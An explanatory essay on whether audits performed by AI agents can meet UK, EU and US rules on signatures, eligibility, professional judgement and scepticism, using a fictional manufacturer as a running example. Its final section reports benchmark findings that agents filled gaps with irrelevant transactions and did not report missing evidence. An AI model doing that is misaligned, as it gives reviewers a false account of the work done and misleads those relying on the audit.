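# Can an audit performed by an AI system meet legal and professional standards of accountability?

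## What an audit is, and what it means for an AI system to perform one

In an audit, someone independent of a subject examines it against stated criteria and reports an opinion. The best-known kind is the audit of a company's annual accounts. The law in the UK, the EU and the US requires many companies to have one, and an audit required by law is called a statutory audit. A licensed person or firm must issue the opinion, and courts and regulators can hold that person or firm responsible if the work behind it was poor.

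Until recently, people did nearly all audit work, with software to help them sort and add. The largest audit firms now give parts of it to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps with some freedom to decide how. This raises the question of whether an audit performed by an AI system can still meet the legal and professional rules on who is accountable for it.

### The three parties and the opinion

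Every audit involves someone who reports, someone who checks the report and someone who relies on it. In a company audit, the directors prepare the accounts. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers rely on those accounts but cannot inspect the books themselves, and they know that directors have reasons to make the company's results look better than they were. The auditor checks the accounts on their behalf. The company pays the auditor's fee, which is one reason the rules on independence are strict.

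Aldermoor Pumps Ltd, a fictional British manufacturer, has 210 employees, revenue of £40 million and profit before tax of £3 million. It is too large for the UK's small-company audit exemption. Its auditor checks the accounts against criteria, in this case an accounting framework, which is a published set of rules on what accounts must contain and how to measure it. Under one rule, inventory is valued at what it cost or what it would sell for, whichever is lower. Without such a rule, nobody could say whether Aldermoor's inventory figure of £6 million was right.

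To find out, the auditor gathers audit evidence, the information that supports the opinion. Staff read invoices and contracts, ask the bank to confirm balances, watch the company count its stock, redo calculations and question managers. Standards require the evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. A letter straight from the bank is better evidence of a cash balance than a spreadsheet from the finance director. The team records the procedures, evidence and conclusion for each part of the audit in a workpaper.

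Auditors look for material misstatements rather than every error. A misstatement is material if it is serious enough to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and it can be an error or an omission. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of profit before tax, which is £150,000 for Aldermoor. This is only a starting point, because a smaller error can also be material, for instance if it hides a breach of a loan agreement.

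Nor do auditors promise certainty. A full audit opinion expresses reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Textbooks often write the remaining risk as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk for Aldermoor's inventory and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%, so the tests must be good enough to catch a material error seven times out of eight. In practice, most auditors rate the risks as high, medium or low instead of multiplying percentages, but they still test more thoroughly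 where errors are more likely.

AI's most obvious effect is on detection risk. Auditors have traditionally tested samples because nobody could check everything. Software that tests every transaction removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but it can still misread a document or accept a false one.

At the end of the audit, the auditor issues a report with an opinion. In the UK, a clean opinion states that the accounts give a true and fair view. If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the directors will not correct, or cannot get enough evidence, the auditor must disclose this in the report. In the worst cases, the auditor rejects the accounts as a whole or declines to give any opinion.

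The engagement partner is the individual in the audit firm who is responsible for a particular audit and its report. The firm employs the staff, supplies the methods and software, and runs a system of quality management, the firm-wide policies and checks meant to ensure that every audit meets the standards. Five bodies write or enforce most of the rules that matter here:

- The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international auditing standards, which the UK and most EU countries use in some form.
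- The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the international code of ethics, including its rules on independence.
- The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK and issues the UK versions of the auditing standards.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US public companies and inspects their work.
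- The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the standards for audits of private US companies. In October 2026 it issued a practice aid on AI for auditors, which Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, describes.

### Four levels of AI performance

"An AI audit" can mean anything from a chatbot that looks up accounting rules to a machine that issues opinions. Four levels cover the range:

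1. AI assists a human procedure. An auditor tests Aldermoor's leases and has an AI system summarise the contracts first.
2. AI performs procedures and a human reviews each one. An agent tests the leases and writes the workpaper, and an auditor goes through that workpaper and the evidence behind it before accepting the conclusion.
3. AI performs nearly the whole audit, and a human handles exceptions and signs. Agents plan the work, test the balances and draft the conclusions. The engagement partner looks at what the agents flag and signs the report.
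4. AI performs the audit and issues the report with no human.

Suppose Aldermoor's audit firm gives the work to an AI agent, which prepares the eight main workpapers. Because the agent cannot attend the stock count in person, a trainee goes instead and uploads the count sheets and photographs.

| Workpaper | What the AI agent does |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Matches every sales invoice to an order, a dispatch note and a payment |
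| Trade receivables (£7 million) | Compares customers' balances with payments after the year end and estimates bad debts |
| Inventory (£6 million) | Recalculates costs, compares count sheets with the ledger, looks for stock that may sell below cost |
| Plant and machinery | Traces new purchases to invoices and recalculates depreciation |
| Payables and accruals | Searches later invoices and payments for debts missing from the accounts |
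| Cash and borrowings | Agrees balances to the bank's confirmations and checks the loan terms |
| Warranty provision (£0.9 million) | Forecasts repair costs from past claims |
| Going concern | Tests the directors' cash forecast for at least the next twelve months |

This audit could be at level 2 or level 3, depending on what people do with the agent's output. If they go through all eight workpapers and their evidence, it is at level 2. If the agent flags the warranty provision and going concern, and the partner reads only those two and signs, it is at level 3. The software and the files may be identical in both cases, so a firm's description of its technology is weak evidence of the level at which it works. How its people use the output is harder to see from outside.

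### Where the large firms stand in late 2026

The four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) all have AI agents in their audit platforms. They report that their routine use is at levels 1 and 2.

EY (2026) announced in April that it was building a multi-agent framework into Canvas, the platform its 130,000 assurance staff use, and said that this put AI into all phases of the audit at once. That describes how widely EY uses AI more than how much of the audit work AI does. Christopher Alkan, a business journalist writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, reports that EY's agents could at that stage help assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer staff questions with references to sources. Agents to gather evidence and prepare workpapers, which would matter most to Aldermoor, were due later in 2026.

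Other firms had already put AI into the testing itself. KPMG (2025) released agents that trace recorded expenses to the documents behind them (vouching) and look for liabilities missing from a company's accounts. PwC's Evidence Match tool automatically compares two records. A PwC partner quoted in CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's 'next generation' audit* (2025) expected auditors to use it for payables, receivables, fixed assets and cash, which make up most of the balance sheet of a company like Aldermoor.

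In June, Deloitte launched a network of AI agents for its nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff, who are to "supervise, validate, and work alongside AI" (Deloitte, 2026). The agents' tasks include extracting data and analysing evidence, according to Consulting.ca's *Deloitte upgrades its Omnia audit platform* (2026). Two months earlier, Will Bible, who leads Deloitte's digital audit products, had told a PCAOB advisory group that nothing was yet challenging the role of people in evaluating primary evidence, though he allowed that this could change (CFO Brew, *How AI is reshaping the audit*). The two statements are compatible if staff still evaluate whatever the agents analyse, which would be level 2.

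A KPMG trial called Project Exponential is the nearest thing to level 3. Two partners, a director and a group of managers and junior staff spent four months building more than 100 agents, which then worked on the accounts of a mid-sized UK listed company in the FTSE 250 index, alongside a conventional audit. The agents gathered and analysed data in every phase of the audit and drafted preliminary conclusions, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. KPMG did not use the result to sign off the accounts.

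Kobie (2026) reports in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* that staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and approved the results. Staff also stepped in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's records. So the trial had the scope of level 3 and the checking of level 2.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that the AI audit agreed with the normal one "in most cases" and sometimes asked better questions (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*; Kobie). The result is real but limited, because KPMG judged its own trial and the trial covered only one company. Agreement with a human team also does not show that either was right, since both can miss the same misstatement. And agreement in most cases is a low standard for an audit. Aldermoor's audit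 would still fail if seven of eight workpapers were sound but the eighth missed a material error in inventory.

PwC has tested full AI audits in parallel with human ones too, its global assurance leader told the *Financial Times*. Beyond that come the plans:

- KPMG intends to extend its trial to as many as 20 larger audits, though Burnet warned that few companies have clean enough data. In the US it launched a new agent-based platform in November 2026 and plans to use it in all private company audits from 2027, according to Umesh (2026), in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US*.
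- EY expects its agents to support all audit activities from end to end by 2028.
- PwC said in October 2025 that an end-to-end, AI-integrated process would be in place for audits of calendar 2026.

The PwC executive who gave the date added "That's our hope", CFO Brew reported, but Alkan treats the date as settled and concludes that the pilot phase is over. Auditors do much of their work on calendar 2026 accounts in early 2027, so the outcome is not yet known. An end-to-end process also need not be level 3. Accounting Times' *PwC Australia rolls out pilot program for AI-assisted full audits* (2025) describes agents that would assess risks, design the audit plan and test balances and controls, while auditors would still supply context and make decisions.

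None of these plans is for level 4. "I don't think AI will ever run an audit," Burnet said, and EY calls its model "human-led, agent-operated". The firms have a commercial interest in saying this, because they sell the judgement of licensed people. They also have little choice while only those people can legally sign an audit.

### Doing the work and answering for it

The case against AI-performed audits is short:

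1. The rules require someone to judge the evidence, supervise the work, stay independent of the company, sign the report and answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot be that someone.
3. So an audit that an AI system performs does not meet the rules.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows at level 4, because nobody else is there to fill the role. At levels 2 and 3 it does not follow as it stands, because a person signs and can answer for the audit. The first premise is about who holds a responsibility, while the conclusion is about who did the work, and audit firms have always separated the two. In a conventional audit of Aldermoor, a trainee tests the invoices, a manager reviews the file and the partner signs. The trainee is not allowed to sign either, and nobody thinks this makes the audit fail.

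The argument extends to levels 2 and 3 only if the responsible person must do the work, or at least control and understand it to a degree that is impossible when an AI system has done it. The comparison with the trainee suggests that requiring the person to do the work is too strong. Requiring control and understanding is more plausible, because a trainee differs from an AI agent in ways that may matter. The partner once did the trainee's job and knows where trainees go wrong, and a trainee who invents a test result can lose their career over it. Much of the dispute is about whether a partner can control and understand an agent's work as well by other means, such as logs, repeated tests or a second system that checks the first.

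The second premise also combines three claims that rest on different grounds, so one may fail while the others hold. The claim that an AI system cannot sign rests on statute, which a legislature could change. The claim that it cannot judge is about ability, and could become false as systems improve. The claim that it cannot answer for the work seems to depend on whether it has anything to lose.

A firm that accepts responsibility for an audit must also have done the work to support its opinion. PCAOB inspectors check for that work even when a solvent firm has willingly signed the report. The most serious deficiencies in the PCAOB's *2025 inspection report on PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) are in audits where the firm issued its report without sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion.

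Suppose Aldermoor holds £600,000 of parts for a pump it no longer makes. The agent examines past sales of spares, concludes that the parts will sell for more than they cost, and marks the inventory workpaper as having no exceptions. The partner sees only that mark and signs. The agent may well be right, and the firm will pay if it is wrong. But the possible loss is four times the materiality threshold, and no person has judged whether the parts will sell.

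## Who may be an auditor and sign the report

By law, an AI system cannot be the auditor or sign the audit report in the UK, the EU or the US. In the UK and the EU, a qualified human must sign. In the US, the audit firm signs a public company's audit report, and a separate public form names the partner who led the work. But all three let unlicensed staff do much of the work, so the signing rules leave many questions unresolved at levels 2 and 3, where a person signs for work that AI agents have done.

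### The UK and the EU

Aldermoor appoints a firm as its auditor. Under section 503 of the Companies Act 2006, the firm's "senior statutory auditor" signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. This is a human being, normally the engagement partner. Section 504 lets the firm choose the person, but they must be eligible to be Aldermoor's auditor in their own right.

Section 1212 of the *Companies Act 2006* makes an individual or firm eligible to be an auditor if it belongs to a recognised supervisory body, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and meets that body's rules. The FRC's *Eligibility Criteria* (2025) requires each individual responsible for a firm's audits to have an audit qualification, a practising certificate, recent audit experience and continuing training. Qualified people or firms must also control the firm. The Act's schedule on *Recognised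 supervisory bodies* (2022) defines control as a majority of the votes among the firm's members and on its board, although one seat is enough on a board of two.

HMRC's *Enquiry Manual*, a guide for inspectors at the UK tax authority, states that far fewer accountants are allowed to sign an audit report than belong to the professional bodies. Trainees can still do much of the audit work.

The European Union's rules are similar but more explicit about requiring a human. *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006), the Audit Directive, defines a statutory auditor as "a natural person", meaning a human being, approved by a member state. An audit firm can be any kind of legal entity, but a state may approve it only if the natural persons who carry out its audits are themselves approved, and if qualified people or other audit firms hold most of its votes and most of its management seats.

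The usual route to approval is a theory course, a professional exam and at least three years of practical training, two thirds of it with an approved auditor or firm. An AI system might well pass the exam, but it still could not be approved by this route because it is not a natural person.

When a firm does the audit, at least the statutory auditor who carried it out on the firm's behalf must sign the report. In February 2026, when the large firms were already using AI agents, EU lawmakers replaced the directive's paragraph on approving audit firms but kept the requirement for natural persons. The change came in a package mainly about sustainability reporting, so it is weak evidence that they considered and rejected AI auditors.

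### The US

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, only a firm registered with the PCAOB may issue an audit report on a US public company. The firm can be a partnership, a company or another legal entity, and the rule doesn't require the auditor to be a human being. The requirement for a human comes from state law, which in most states follows some version of the Uniform Accountancy Act. This model law reserves audit reports to licensed accountants and firms. It also requires licensed accountants to hold most of a firm's ownership and votes, and a licensed individual to be responsible for supervising the audit work.

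The PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the standard on clean audit reports, requires the firm's signature on the report but makes naming the engagement partner optional. In practice, a partner signs the firm's name. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, also states in Regulation S-X that the accountant's report "shall be signed manually", a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Accountants' reports and attestation reports*.

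The firm names the partner in a separate document, the PCAOB's *Form AP*, which it files for each public company audit. The form gives the partner's full name and a ten-digit number that lets investors follow the partner from one audit to the next. A partner or officer signs the form by typing their name, and certifies that they have reviewed it. This certification does not cover the audit, and the person who signs need not be the engagement partner.

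This arrangement is a compromise. According to the PCAOB's *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants*, a US Treasury advisory committee recommended in 2008 that the PCAOB consider requiring engagement partners to sign the audit report, and the PCAOB consulted on the idea the next year. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) records the dispute that followed. Investors generally wanted a signature or a name in the report itself, and some commenters argued that partners would work more carefully if they were publicly named. Many accounting firms answered that internal reviews, regulators and lawsuits already held partners to account. Others objected that naming one person would misrepresent a group effort.

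The PCAOB agreed that publicity should strengthen partners' incentives. It moved the partner's name to a separate form mainly because of worries about legal liability, and because a person named in the report might have had to consent each time a company used it to sell securities.

The compromise could matter more if AI agents replace most of the staff under the partner. The audit would then depend more on how carefully the partner works, and a personal signature may make the partner more careful, if its supporters are right. India also requires a personal signature, and Taxmann's *Eligibility* quotes the Indian rule that only partners who are chartered accountants may sign for a firm.

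### What a signature does

A signature on an audit report has three functions: identifying who issued the report, adopting the opinion as someone's own conclusion, and accepting the consequences if the opinion turns out to have no proper basis. A partner who signs Aldermoor's report with a pen performs all three at once, but existing rules already separate them.

An EU member state can withhold the auditor's signature from the public if publishing it would seriously endanger someone, as long as the regulator knows the name. An auditor whose name is withheld has still adopted the opinion. In the US, under another SEC rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a typed name is not enough for electronic filings. Each signatory must also sign a separate document, by hand or electronically, adopting the typed signature, and the filer must keep that document for five years. In the UK, under section 504,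 signing does not expose the senior statutory auditor to any civil liability they would not otherwise have. Aldermoor can sue the firm, regardless of who signed the report, because the firm is its auditor.

Software can apply a signature in several ways, and they perform different functions.

| What happens | Identifies the issuer? | Adopts the opinion? | Accepts consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
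| The partner approves the opinion, then software applies the partner's signature | Yes | Yes, the partner does | Yes |
| Software applies the partner's signature once all workpapers are marked complete | Yes | No person has adopted this opinion | The firm very probably remains bound |
| Software signs in its own name | It names a tool and leaves out the firm | Doubtful | No |

The top row is harmless because the software does only what a pen does. In the bottom row, Aldermoor's shareholders can pursue only the firm that ran the software. A Canadian tribunal took that view of a chatbot in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the decision as a direct refusal to treat the AI system as separate from the airline.

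Automatic signing is the difficult case, because the report would look exactly like one that a partner had considered. In the UK, a court might accept that a partner who switched on the system had signed in the sense of section 503, though Parliament probably didn't intend that. The argument for automatic signing is better in the US, because the signature is the firm's and companies already act through software. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that electronic agents conclude trades and negotiate digital contracts on behalf of humans.

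But a contract needs only a party that agrees to be bound, while an audit opinion also reports that the auditor examined evidence and reached a conclusion. Under AS 3101, the report must state that the auditor *believes* the audit provides a reasonable basis for the opinion. It is hard to see how a firm can believe this about the audit of Aldermoor's accounts if nobody in the firm has looked at it.

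### A partner who signs without reading

A human signature does not guarantee that anyone has reviewed the audit either. Aldermoor's engagement partner could get a message that the agents have finished and sign without reading the file. This would satisfy section 503 in form, although the partner would have adopted the opinion in name only. The signature would still identify the partner and the firm, and neither could escape responsibility by admitting that the partner had not read the file.

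The Audit Directive gives the best textual ground for objecting to a partner who signs without looking at anything. It requires the signatory to be the auditor "carrying out" the audit for the firm, and this partner arguably has not done so. The European Union definition of a key audit partner also covers any statutory auditor who signs the report, so the partner cannot claim that the signature was only a formality. In the UK and the US, the signature rules themselves contain little that prohibits this conduct, but it breaches the auditing standards on supervision and review.

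Partners could always sign a trainee's file without reading it, but AI makes this easier because agents can finish in an evening what used to take a team weeks. AuditFile's suite, launched in September 2026, shows what this may look like. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AuditFile Launches Agentic AI Orchestrator Suite*, the firm assigns, tracks and reviews AI agents and human staff in the same way, and a partner can get an Apple Watch notification when the agents finish and approve the work from an iPhone. Approving on a phone does not prove that the partner read nothing, though eight workpapers with their invoices and contracts are a lot to read on one. The product also logs every action by agents and people, which could help an inspector work out what the partner did before approving.

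### A firm staffed by AI agents

A qualified auditor could go further and set up a firm with no employees, only AI agents. In the UK, this firm could be eligible to audit Aldermoor, because the FRC's criteria provide for sole practitioners and set no minimum number of staff. A sole practitioner must have the right qualifications, carry insurance and take charge of the firm's compliance. Even if the firm were eligible, passing its first inspection would probably depend on whether one person could properly supervise that many agents.

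One FRC condition that could cause trouble requires a firm to prevent unqualified individuals, and outsiders who are not registered auditors, from influencing how it conducts an audit where this would probably affect the audit's independence or integrity. The wording does not seem to cover an AI agent, which is neither an individual nor a legal person, but it does cover the people who build the agent. If a supplier's engineers decide how the agents test stock and which exceptions they report, unqualified people may have a large influence over the audit. Ordinary software is presumably acceptable, since most of it has no likely effect on independence or integrity, but a supplier that also sold accounting software to Aldermoor might affect them.

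Without the qualified auditor, the firm does not qualify, because no eligible individual is responsible for its audits and nobody can sign the reports. An equivalent US firm would have no licensed accountant to supervise the work and nobody whose first and last name could go on Form AP.

Some companies that build AI for auditors are working through existing firms. SiliconANGLE's *Modus secures $85M to expand AI-powered audit and accounting partnerships* (2026) reports that Modus, a start-up founded in 2025, raised the money in part to invest in and partner with established accounting firms. This is consistent with rules that reserve licences and majority votes for accountants, but a start-up would want those firms' clients and experienced staff even without such rules.

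### A company controlled by software

Shawn Bayern, a US law professor, has argued for more than a decade that software can control a company with no human owners at all. The idea, which Bayern (2014) introduced in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners are called members. It works like this:

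1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC, provides that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software and some money to the LLC.
4. The person withdraws. The LLC now has no members, but the agreement still binds it.

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern reasons that a legally enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. The software does not become a legal person, but it can own property and make contracts through a company. Häusermann's reply from the perspective of Swiss law, *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, calls the result "de facto legal personhood".

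One objection is that an LLC cannot survive for long without members. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) finds that this depends on the statute. A uniform act that states can adopt lets a memberless LLC continue for 90 days, while another statute allows 180 days or whatever period the operating agreement sets, which could be very long.

Bayern (2019) has a second answer, which does not require a company with no members. He questions whether such a company really differs from an LLC with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, if at all. He adds that one permissive state would be enough, because courts elsewhere generally decide disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the place where it was formed.

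Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects other critics' predictions that courts will block such companies because they are too strange, because judges will fear robots, or because law exists to promote human rights. He may be right that the statutes allow such companies, but no court seems to have ruled on one, and his view remains an argument about how judges should read the statutes.

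Even if he is right about all of it, the company would still not qualify as an auditor. The UK test of control depends on who holds the votes, so the company fails it whether its members are powerless or it has no members at all. The EU and most US states also require qualified people to hold a majority of the votes, directly or through other audit firms. Forming the company in a permissive state would not help, because that settles how the company runs itself, while a licence concerns what it may do for the public. In the UK and the EU, an eligible human must also sign the report.

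Software could nonetheless control an audit firm in practice. If qualified partners hold all the votes but always vote as the software recommends, the firm passes all these ownership tests. The tests establish who has the power to decide, so a regulator would need other evidence to find out whether the partners use that power.

### Legal personality for AI

Instead of relying on Bayern's workaround, a legislature could make AI systems legal persons, able to hold rights and duties in their own name as companies do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no AI system has this status so far, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against it.

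Supporters argue that the law should recognise AI systems as actors with rights and obligations because they now do work that involves independent judgement. Recognition could also help a court identify which AI to hold responsible, which is difficult when an agent may run as thousands of copies that last for minutes and share no fixed identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal entity for this purpose, the A-corp, made up of a changing collection of AIs that the law would treat as a single actor. An A-corp could give an audit regulator one stable entity to register, inspect and strike off.

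The best-known critics of legal personality for AI are the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. In *Of, For, and By the People*, a response to talk in the European Parliament of "electronic persons", they call AI personality "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They review earlier legal fictions of personhood that led to abuse or incoherence, and conclude that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs the doubtful moral interests that personality might protect.

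The law holds companies responsible even though they are artificial persons. *From Slaves to Synths?* distinguishes them from AI systems because a company is a group of humans, and its decisions can be traced back to people. An AI system with legal personhood might have no people behind it, and a liability shield like a company's would then protect whoever profited from it. The paper calls the result "responsibility without retribution". *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly points out that nobody can put an AI system in jail.

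New legal persons can also gain rights that nobody planned for. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) recounts, the US Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that freedom of speech applies to corporations, and ruled in 2014 that privately held corporations can exercise religion.

The critics have the stronger case on audits, although the complaint that an AI has nothing to lose is not decisive, since an A-corp could hold money and insurance. An audit firm can already be a legal person with money and insurance, and it can be sued, inspected and struck off. Adding another entity for the AI would give Aldermoor's shareholders little they do not already have. It could leave them worse off if the firm shifted responsibility to an entity with fewer assets.

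Legal personality alone would not allow an AI system to sign an audit report. Large audit firms are already legal persons, but in the UK and the EU a human being must still sign for them. A legislature that wanted AI systems to issue audit reports would have to change the eligibility and signature rules. It could do that without making AI a legal person, by accepting the firm's own signature, as the US does for public companies, and no longer requiring a licensed individual to take responsibility for it.

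## Professional judgement, scepticism and competence

Rules on licences and signatures determine who issues an audit opinion, and auditing standards also govern how the auditor reaches it. An auditor must be competent, take due care, exercise professional judgement and stay sceptical. A firm that gives the work to AI agents still has these duties.

Whether an AI system could meet these duties depends on what they mean and on how well AI systems audit. The standards set criteria for the quality of an auditor's decisions, but they also assume that trained people make the important ones. In the most direct test so far, the best AI agent got about 96% of the checked points in routine workpapers right, but made at least one error in about three in ten workpapers. There is much less evidence on harder tasks, such as recognising fraud.

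### What the standards require

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022) defines professional judgement as applying relevant training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions about what to do in a particular audit. The international ISA 200, quoted in ACCA's *ISA 200*, uses the same definition. Auditors need judgement to set the materiality threshold, choose tests, decide whether they have enough evidence and assess the directors' estimates. They need it for the £600,000 of parts for Aldermoor's discontinued pump because no rule gives the parts' value, so someone has to decide how well past sales of spares predict future sales.

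Professional scepticism is "an attitude that includes a questioning mind", alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. Auditors may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it, but they may not settle for weak evidence, even if the finance director has a long record of honesty.

The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the US standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, describes scepticism largely in terms of conduct. Auditors must weigh evidence that supports or contradicts management, make no assumption about whether management is honest, and not accept evidence that is less than persuasive. They must also consider possible bias, including their own.

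Due care, under the same standard, concerns "what the auditor does and how well the auditor does it". It includes diligence, scepticism and integrity, but it does not require the auditor to be right. The PCAOB's *AS 1015*, which AS 1000 replaced, quoted a legal treatise under which a skilled person answers for "good faith and integrity, but not for infallibility". The UK standard is similar. If a material error in Aldermoor's inventory came to light next year, the error alone would not show that the audit was bad. The audit is judged on whether the auditor did suitable work, obtained enough good evidence and issued a report that the evidence supported.

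Competence is the knowledge, skill and ability to perform assigned activities, so the trainee who attends Aldermoor's stock count needs less of it than the partner who assesses whether the company can survive the next twelve months.

### Quality of work or a trained mind

Suppose the agent reasons about the obsolete parts as well as any partner would, but no person has considered the matter. The auditor has exercised professional judgement if the standards are read as requiring only work of a certain quality, whoever or whatever does it, but not if they are read as requiring a trained, licensed person to make the judgement.

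Several passages support the quality reading. Under the UK standard, one can evaluate a judgement by whether it competently applies auditing and accounting principles and fits the facts known up to the date of the report. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must also be able to understand the significant judgements from the file. An inspector could apply both tests without knowing whether a person or an AI agent did the reasoning.

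Other passages suggest that the auditor is a trained person. The FRC standard defines the auditor as the person or persons conducting the audit or, where applicable, the firm. The "distinguishing feature" of an auditor's judgement is that it comes from someone whose training, knowledge and experience have helped them develop the necessary competence. Under AS 1000, auditors are expected to build that competence through academic education, supervised professional experience and continuing training, which describes a person's career better than the development of a computer program.

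The passages are consistent if training determines who may make a judgement and quality determines whether the judgement was good. Even so, it goes too far to require that the person making a judgement be licensed, because the definition of the auditor includes members of the engagement team, many of whom are unlicensed trainees. The standards also allow firms to use software for individual tests. AS 1000 does require the engagement partner to determine that the significant judgements are appropriate and that sufficient evidence supports them.

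The agent can collect the sales history of Aldermoor's parts and draft the reasoning, but someone with an auditor's training has to decide whether the reasoning is sound. At level 2, the person who reviews every workpaper makes that decision. At level 3, a person makes it only if the partner considers the parts, whether or not the agent flagged them.

A defender of the quality reading could reply that the auditor can also be a firm, which has no mind and takes no exams. If a firm can exercise judgement through its staff, perhaps it can also do so through its software. This reply has some force, but firms have so far had training and experience only through their people, and the UK standard specifically refers to those qualities.

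### The argument that AI cannot exercise judgement

A stronger claim is that no AI system can exercise professional judgement, however well a firm organises the work. The argument runs like this:

1. An audit requires professional judgement and scepticism.
2. Judgement requires an auditor's training, knowledge and experience, which an AI system does not have.
3. Scepticism requires a questioning mind, which an AI system does not have.
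4. AI systems also weigh evidence less reliably than competent auditors do.
5. So an AI system cannot supply the judgement and scepticism that an audit requires.

The standards require both qualities of the auditor, so an agent need not have them if the person who reviews its work does. This reply holds for level 2 but not for level 4.

AI systems arguably have plenty of training and knowledge. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams in 2023. Experience is harder to match, but the UK standard values it because it helps auditors become competent. If an agent became competent another way, its lack of experience would matter less. It might still lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how Aldermoor's warehouse manager reacts to questions about old stock.

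AS 1000 translates the attitude of scepticism into conduct, which is the best answer to the point about minds. An inspector who opens Aldermoor's file can see whether a trainee or an agent compared a customer's payment with the bank statement, noticed a discrepancy and asked for more evidence, but cannot see the attitude of either. A critic can answer that scepticism matters most when no procedure specifies where to look, and that an agent may complete every listed step without questioning anything else. That worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what agents will miss, so it can be tested.

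The argument therefore depends mostly on reliability. The best reply is that human auditors also miss things, and that an AI system needs to match them rather than be perfect. Whether it does depends on how its error rate compares with theirs.

### How well AI agents complete workpapers

In *FinancialAuditBench*, released in September 2026, Huang, Babu and colleagues tested eleven AI models on work that audit firms usually give to junior staff. Because real audit files are confidential, they built six fictional companies in manufacturing and staffing services, with an average of 179 files each.

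To make the companies realistic, the team collected statistics from real audits and added random noise, which limits what anyone can infer about a single client. A program then drew some figures from these statistics and calculated the rest so that the documents would agree. For example, it drew a company's revenue and its ratio of payroll to revenue based on its industry, then multiplied the two to get its payroll. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours building and checking the material.

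In each of 45 completion tasks, an agent received a company's files, the audit plan, the assessed risks and a blank workpaper that listed the procedures to perform. Auditors helped write and check a rubric with about ten points per workpaper. Under strict scoring, a workpaper passes only if it meets every applicable point. Partial credit is the share of points it meets. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 3,960 attempts.

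| Model (developer) | Attempts that passed strictly | Partial credit | Tasks passed in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69.17% | 95.84% | 44.44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 65.83% | 94.81% | 31.11% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 47.22% | 91.12% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 43.61% | 90.95% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 27.50% | 87.88% | 18% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44% of the tasks on every attempt and failed about 13% every time. On the rest, its results varied between attempts. This variation makes the agent hard for an audit firm to rely on, because one good result does not show that it will do the same job properly next year.

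The ranking depends partly on settings. Most models ran at medium reasoning effort, which limits how long they work on a problem. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's strict pass rate rose from 43.61% to 71.11%, slightly above the best result in the main comparison. Each workpaper at that setting cost about $8 and took about 25 minutes. Nobody seems to have published scores for later models, which may well do better.

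Results also varied greatly by area. Across all models, 95% of attempts at checking that a company's list of accounting entries was complete passed. Only 8% passed for revenue and 4% for receivables, two of the most important areas at Aldermoor. Even in those two areas, agents got most points right, but rarely all of them.

Auditors who compared the agents' work with reference answers found four recurring errors:

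- Agents changed one part of a workpaper without following the effects. For instance, they added figures to a table that should not have counted towards the column total.
- They stopped searching too early. A schedule of shipments around the year end lacked a detail they needed, and they concluded that it was unavailable although the full shipping log contained it.
- They relied on weak sources, such as the company's own report of cash received when they should have used a bank statement.
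- They were reluctant to leave an item open. When a procedure called for records from after the year end and the files contained none, agents wrote up transactions from the year itself instead of reporting that they could not do the test.

The first two errors are mostly lapses of care. Relying on the company's own report is a failure of scepticism under AS 1000, because the agent settles for less persuasive evidence. Filling a gap with irrelevant transactions is probably worse, because a reviewer who would have noticed a blank space can no longer see that evidence is missing.

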